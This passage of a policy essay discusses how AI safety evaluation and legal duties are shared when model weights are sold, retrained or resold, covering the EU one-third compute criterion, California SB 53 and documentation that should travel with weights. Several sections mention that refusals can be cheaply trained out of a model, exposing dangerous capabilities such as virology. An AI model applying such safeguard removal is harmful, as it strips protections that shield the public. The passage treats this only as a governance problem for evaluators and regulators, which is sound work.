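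This comparison is less fair when the fault is a dangerous capability. An original model that can explain how to make a pathogen but is trained to refuse will pass the test, and a version with the refusals trained out will fail. Evaluators would then blame the adapter, although the capability came from the supplier. The supplier's share of the evaluation should therefore include testing the model with its refusals removed, so that both sides know which dangerous capabilities it had before the transfer.

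Dividing the tests can also leave some dangers untested. A supplier that tested retraining and a hospital that tested its own library could each test properly and still miss a danger that appears only when retraining and the library are combined, as in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments. The contract should therefore list the tests and name who runs each one. If nobody has accepted a test, a sensible default is to make the supplier responsible for it before delivery and the recipient afterwards, since those are the parties that can still act on the result.

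### Regulating the people who modify models

Williams and colleagues consider the related question of how governments should treat "downstream developers", the people and companies that change somebody else's model by training it further or by building software around it that extends what it can do. A recipient that runs a model unchanged is not a downstream developer.

Governments could regulate downstream developers directly. They might have to register, update the supplier's documentation, test the modified model, replace damaged safeguards and report incidents. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification without going through the supplier. But there are thousands of downstream developers, from hobbyists to multinationals, and some would ignore the rules or give up. Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modified model had caused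 concrete harm. They think this may be because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm.

Governments could instead require suppliers to reduce the risks of modification. A supplier might have to vet customers, monitor their fine-tuning, and block or specially check any fine-tuning that uses more than, say, 10% of the computing used to train the original model. The supplier can monitor and block fine-tuning only while it hosts the model. It could avoid such rules by setting up a subsidiary to do the forbidden training, unless the law assigned responsibility to whoever had economic authority over the work.

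One proposed duty would require the supplier to write a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting) with a "buffer" for likely modifications. A recipient such as a hospital could then rely on the supplier's argument instead of writing its own, as long as its changes stayed within the buffer. If this worked, sharing evaluation would take much less effort.

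It is hard to know how large the buffer should be. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) know of no technique for setting an upper bound in advance on how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon. A supplier can still test likely modifications and report the results, as long as nobody treats the report as a guarantee.

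The remaining option is to add no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, under which people can sue for harm caused by carelessness. This is cheap and can cover risks legislators didn't foresee. But an injured person would have to prove that a developer was careless with a model the person can't inspect.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance first, addressing modification risks in any rules for suppliers, and adding duties for a few downstream developers if serious harm continues. That order makes sense for hosted models. For delivered weights, the case for putting duties on the recipient from the start seems stronger, because the supplier can no longer monitor or stop what the recipient does with them.

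### The European one-third criterion

The EU's AI Act does not say when somebody who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

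If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

The criterion still has this form. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the one-third figure and says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists no change to the criterion in the Digital Omnibus, which became applicable in July 2026. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. Its enforcement powers began on August 2, and the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

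Hacker and Holweg describe another test in an earlier draft, under which a modifier would also have become a provider if the original training and the modification together took a model past 10^25 operations for the first time. They approved of this test because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the systemic-risk rules by splitting the training between them. The Commission's FAQ gives only the one-third test.

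### A worked example

Company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and sells it to company B, which trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26.

Under California's SB 53, A has no duties because it used less than the threshold of 10^26 operations. The finished model is above the threshold. If A's compute counts towards B's total, B has the duties of a frontier developer. If it doesn't, which seems the better reading, B has used only a fifth of the threshold amount, and neither A nor B counts as a frontier developer even though their frontier model is on the market.

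A's model is well above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so A must evaluate it before placing it on the EU market. B used 22% as much computing as A (2 ÷ 9), which is less than one third, so B does not become a provider.

If B instead uses 3.5 × 10^25 operations, its share rises to 39% and it becomes the provider of the modified model. B's documentation need only cover the changes. But because A's model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that B's version does too, so B must notify the Commission and assess the risks.

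| | B adds 2 × 10^25 | B adds 3.5 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^26 |
| B's computing as a share of A's | 22% | 39% |
| EU: is B a provider? | No | Yes |
| EU, if B can't find out or estimate A's figure | Yes | Yes |
| California, if A's computing counts towards B | B is a frontier developer | B is a frontier developer |
| California, if only B's own computing counts | B is not | B is not |

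The fourth row is odd because A's silence would make B a provider. B can count the parameters in the weights it has bought, but it may not know how much data A trained them on. If A keeps that figure secret and B can't estimate it, the fixed threshold applies, and B's 2 × 10^25 operations are about six times that threshold. B should therefore insist on getting the figure before it signs.

The EU has a gap similar to California's. If all the figures are divided by ten, A uses 9 × 10^24 operations and B adds 2 × 10^24. The total passes the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but A alone was below it and B's addition is still only 22% of A's compute. Unless the Commission designates the model itself, it is hard to see who would owe the systemic-risk assessment. The test in the earlier draft would have made B responsible.

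### Why computing is a poor sign of changed risk

Some of the most dangerous modifications take very little computing. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and others on ways of improving a model after its main training, which found that fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the computing needed for the original training. For A's model, 1% would be 9 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the amount that would make B a provider. Yet most of the methods studied raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computing would have. That research dates from 2023, and the gains may be different for current models, but B could clearly change the model a great deal while staying well below that threshold. The experiments on open-weight models found that training away refusals also takes little computing.

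Other changes require no training compute. Hacker and Holweg compare a model connected to an ordinary company archive with one connected to the files of a nuclear oversight agency. The weights are identical, but the second system could be far more dangerous. Repurposing a system can matter just as much. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a system designed for a low-risk use and later repurposed for a high-risk one, which can create new legal duties without any retraining.

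The criterion can also err by making B a provider when the main risks have hardly changed. This might happen if B spent 3.5 × 10^25 operations teaching the model to write better Finnish and Hungarian.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) quotes scholars who add that a threshold gives companies an incentive to stay just under it without making their models any safer. Here B would avoid considerable work by stopping at 2.9 × 10^25.

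The Commission's threshold has the advantage that a company can work out how much compute a modification will use before it starts, and a small firm that adapts a model for its own products can be fairly sure that it isn't a provider. The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications currently reach one third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is meant to identify changes so large that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen their effects, and it does not show that smaller changes are safe.

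The alternative is to measure the change itself. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest comparing the two versions' scores across a range of abilities, or comparing their answers question by question. The second method could reveal that a model with the same overall score now fails on different questions. But both methods need extensive testing, and neither can be used until somebody has modified the model.

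Hacker and Holweg aim to get some of the benefit with less work. They would keep the one-third computing threshold and add a "consequence scan", a structured look at who the change might harm and how. If the scan found a major risk, the modifier would become a provider, however little computing it had used.

Williams and colleagues would ask up to three questions:

1. Do the rules already cover the original model?
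2. Has the modifier knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way?
3. If not, does the modifier have some other reason to think that the change could have created an unacceptable risk?

A modifier who answers yes to the first question and to either of the others would have to register and show that the risk is acceptable or that it has dealt with it. This would cover a company that spends a few hundred dollars removing refusals, which the one-third criterion misses. It would be less likely to catch people who weaken safeguards by accident, since they may have no reason to suspect they have done so. The first question would also exempt B in California, because A's model was below the threshold when B bought it. A better version would ask whether the rules cover either the original model or the modified one.

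### What should travel with the weights

The recipient can't do its share of the evaluation without knowing what the supplier did. EU law already requires suppliers to share some of this information. According to the European Commission, a provider must give companies that build systems on its model a description of the intended tasks, the acceptable uses, the technical specifications, what they need to integrate the model, and the kind of data it was trained on. The list does not include the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, which go to the AI Office.

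A fuller file would have at least six parts. The right-hand column gives invented entries for a delivery of model weights to a group of hospitals.

| Part of the file | What it should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | The result for each risk, and how far it is below the supplier's danger threshold | Without refusals, the model came close to expert scores on virology |
| Conditions tested | The version, retraining, tools, languages and number of attempts | English only, with a web browser, ten attempts per task |
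| Known failures | Mistakes the supplier has seen and not fixed | It sometimes invents a dose when the record gives none |
| Required safeguards | The protections that the supplier's safety argument depends on, and who runs them | The hospitals keep logs and limit virology questions to named staff |
| Incident reports | What each side must tell the other, and how quickly | Hospitals report serious incidents within 15 days, and the supplier warns them of any newly found danger |
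| Onward transfer | Who may receive a copy, and on what terms | No copy leaves the group unless the supplier agrees and the new holder accepts this file |

The test conditions are as important as the results. A hospital in Lyon that reads "ten attempts, English only" knows it must test the model in French. A recipient can also see from the required safeguards which of its own practices the supplier's argument depends on. Otherwise, a hospital might stop keeping logs to save storage, without realising that the supplier had counted on them.

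The file should also state how much computing power was used to train the model, because the EU criterion depends on it. It should include a digital fingerprint of the original weights so that anyone can later check which version was tested. The supplier should keep a copy of those weights, because the comparison that Hacker and Holweg propose is impossible without them.

Suppliers will object that such a file would reveal trade secrets, and that a detailed account of how testers got dangerous answers would show others how to get them. These are fair reasons to give the details only to a regulator or an outside evaluator. The hospital still needs to know that the model is dangerous in virology, but it can be told this without seeing the testers' prompts.

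Williams and colleagues draw on similar rules in other industries. American manufacturers of food additives must tell food producers how to use them safely, and EU suppliers of certain chemicals that can be used to make bombs must check that the buyer has a legitimate purpose. A company that modifies a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate, which requires it to test how the new part affects the whole aircraft. The aircraft rule seems the closest to what a hospital should do after retraining a model, because it relies on the original certificate but does not assume that the original tests still hold.

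### One model, two sales

Suppose A sells B all its rights to the model in the worked example, and B adds its 2 × 10^25 operations, weakening some of the refusals. B then sells all the rights to C, a company that has never trained a model. C uses the model to run a public chatbot.

In the EU, A evaluated the model before the first sale. B's share is 22%, so B doesn't have to evaluate the modified version, and A no longer has access to it. The duty to evaluate therefore lapses when B changes the model, between the two sales, and the sale to C does not restore it. C becomes the provider of a *system*, and for an ordinary chatbot its main duty is to tell people they are talking to an AI.

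Hacker and Holweg would make C responsible for the model if C sold it under its own brand, by analogy with the Act's rule for high-risk systems. But they concede that a company could avoid this by choosing a made-up name such as "UnicornGPT".

Suppose A trains a model and sells it to B, which trains it further and sells it to C. In California, whether B owes a transparency report depends on how one reads the definition of a frontier developer. If A's computing counts towards B's total, B owes the report by the time C gets the model. C doesn't take on the duty, because it has trained nothing. If A's computing doesn't count, B never had the duty either.

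B still has some responsibility. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's guide, warns that it isn't always clear whether the original provider, the modifier or both must comply, and recommends settling the matter by contract. Hacker and Holweg argue that under the EU's revised product liability rules, a company that substantially modifies a model counts as its manufacturer and may have to pay for defects. This gives B a reason to test, but claims against B are worth little if it has spent the money from the sale.

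Contracts have a similar weakness when the recipient resells the model. The supplier may have made the recipient promise to keep logs and report incidents, but the new buyer has promised the supplier nothing. The usual remedy is a clause that requires the recipient to impose the same terms on any buyer, including the requirement to pass them on. This clause resembles the end-user undertakings in export control and is as hard to enforce.

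A statutory rule would be more reliable. It could require anyone who passes on the weights of a sufficiently capable model to hand over the file, add the results of tests on whatever they changed, and get the recipient's written acceptance of the remaining duties. B would then have to test for the weakened refusals before selling, however little computing it had used. EU food law already makes businesses record whom they bought from and whom they sold to, an approach known as "one step back – one step forward". With such records, an investigator could test A's original, B's version and C's chatbot in turn to see where a fault first appears.

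### Recipients who can't do their share

When a supplier goes bankrupt, its model may go to the highest bidder. The people who tested the model have left, the results may be in a cloud account that nobody is paying for, and a right to sue the supplier is nearly worthless. The official running the sale has a duty to raise money for creditors and may not think the test results are worth keeping.

The supplier has to prepare for this while it is still solvent, by depositing the file and a copy of the original weights with an independent holder. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of original models, mainly to help settle who caused a fault, and it could also be used here. A store of unpublished weights would attract thieves, so the holder should keep an encrypted copy and leave the key with somebody else. The law could also forbid selling the weights without the file. A buyer with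 no testers would have to hire some before running the model and would presumably bid less, so the creditors would bear part of the cost.

A classified user can't share its evaluation results with the supplier. Los Alamos could find that o3 was useful for designing weapons and be unable to tell OpenAI, while the public was using the same model through ChatGPT. The result would matter most to people who weren't allowed to see it. A military customer's weapons review, if it conducts one, normally stays secret too.

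A government testing centre with cleared staff, such as CAISI, could read the classified results and give the supplier an unclassified instruction, for instance to add a filter on a certain subject or not to publish the weights. The supplier might have to obey without knowing why, which is uncomfortable but better than hearing nothing. For risks that stay inside the laboratory, the user could sign a statement that it had run the agreed tests and that the model had passed. This is weak evidence because the user is judging itself, but it would be stronger if the tester came from a different part of the government than the people who wanted the model.

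An anonymous downloader can't sign anything, and nobody will know if they skip a test. Williams and colleagues accept that many of the duties they suggest for suppliers would be impractical for open models. The supplier can at least publish the file along with the weights. The EU excuses many open-source developers from giving documentation to the companies that build on their models, unless the model has systemic risk.

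People who publish a modified model are easier to reach than people who only download a model, because they usually need a site such as Hugging Face to host it. The site could ask them to name the original model, describe what they changed and say which tests they repeated. A company looking for a customer-service model would then learn whether anyone had tested the version it was about to use, although someone with bad intentions would lie or publish elsewhere. A testing duty can't be enforced against someone who downloads the weights, trains away the refusals and tells nobody, so the supplier has to do that person's testing too before it publishes the model.
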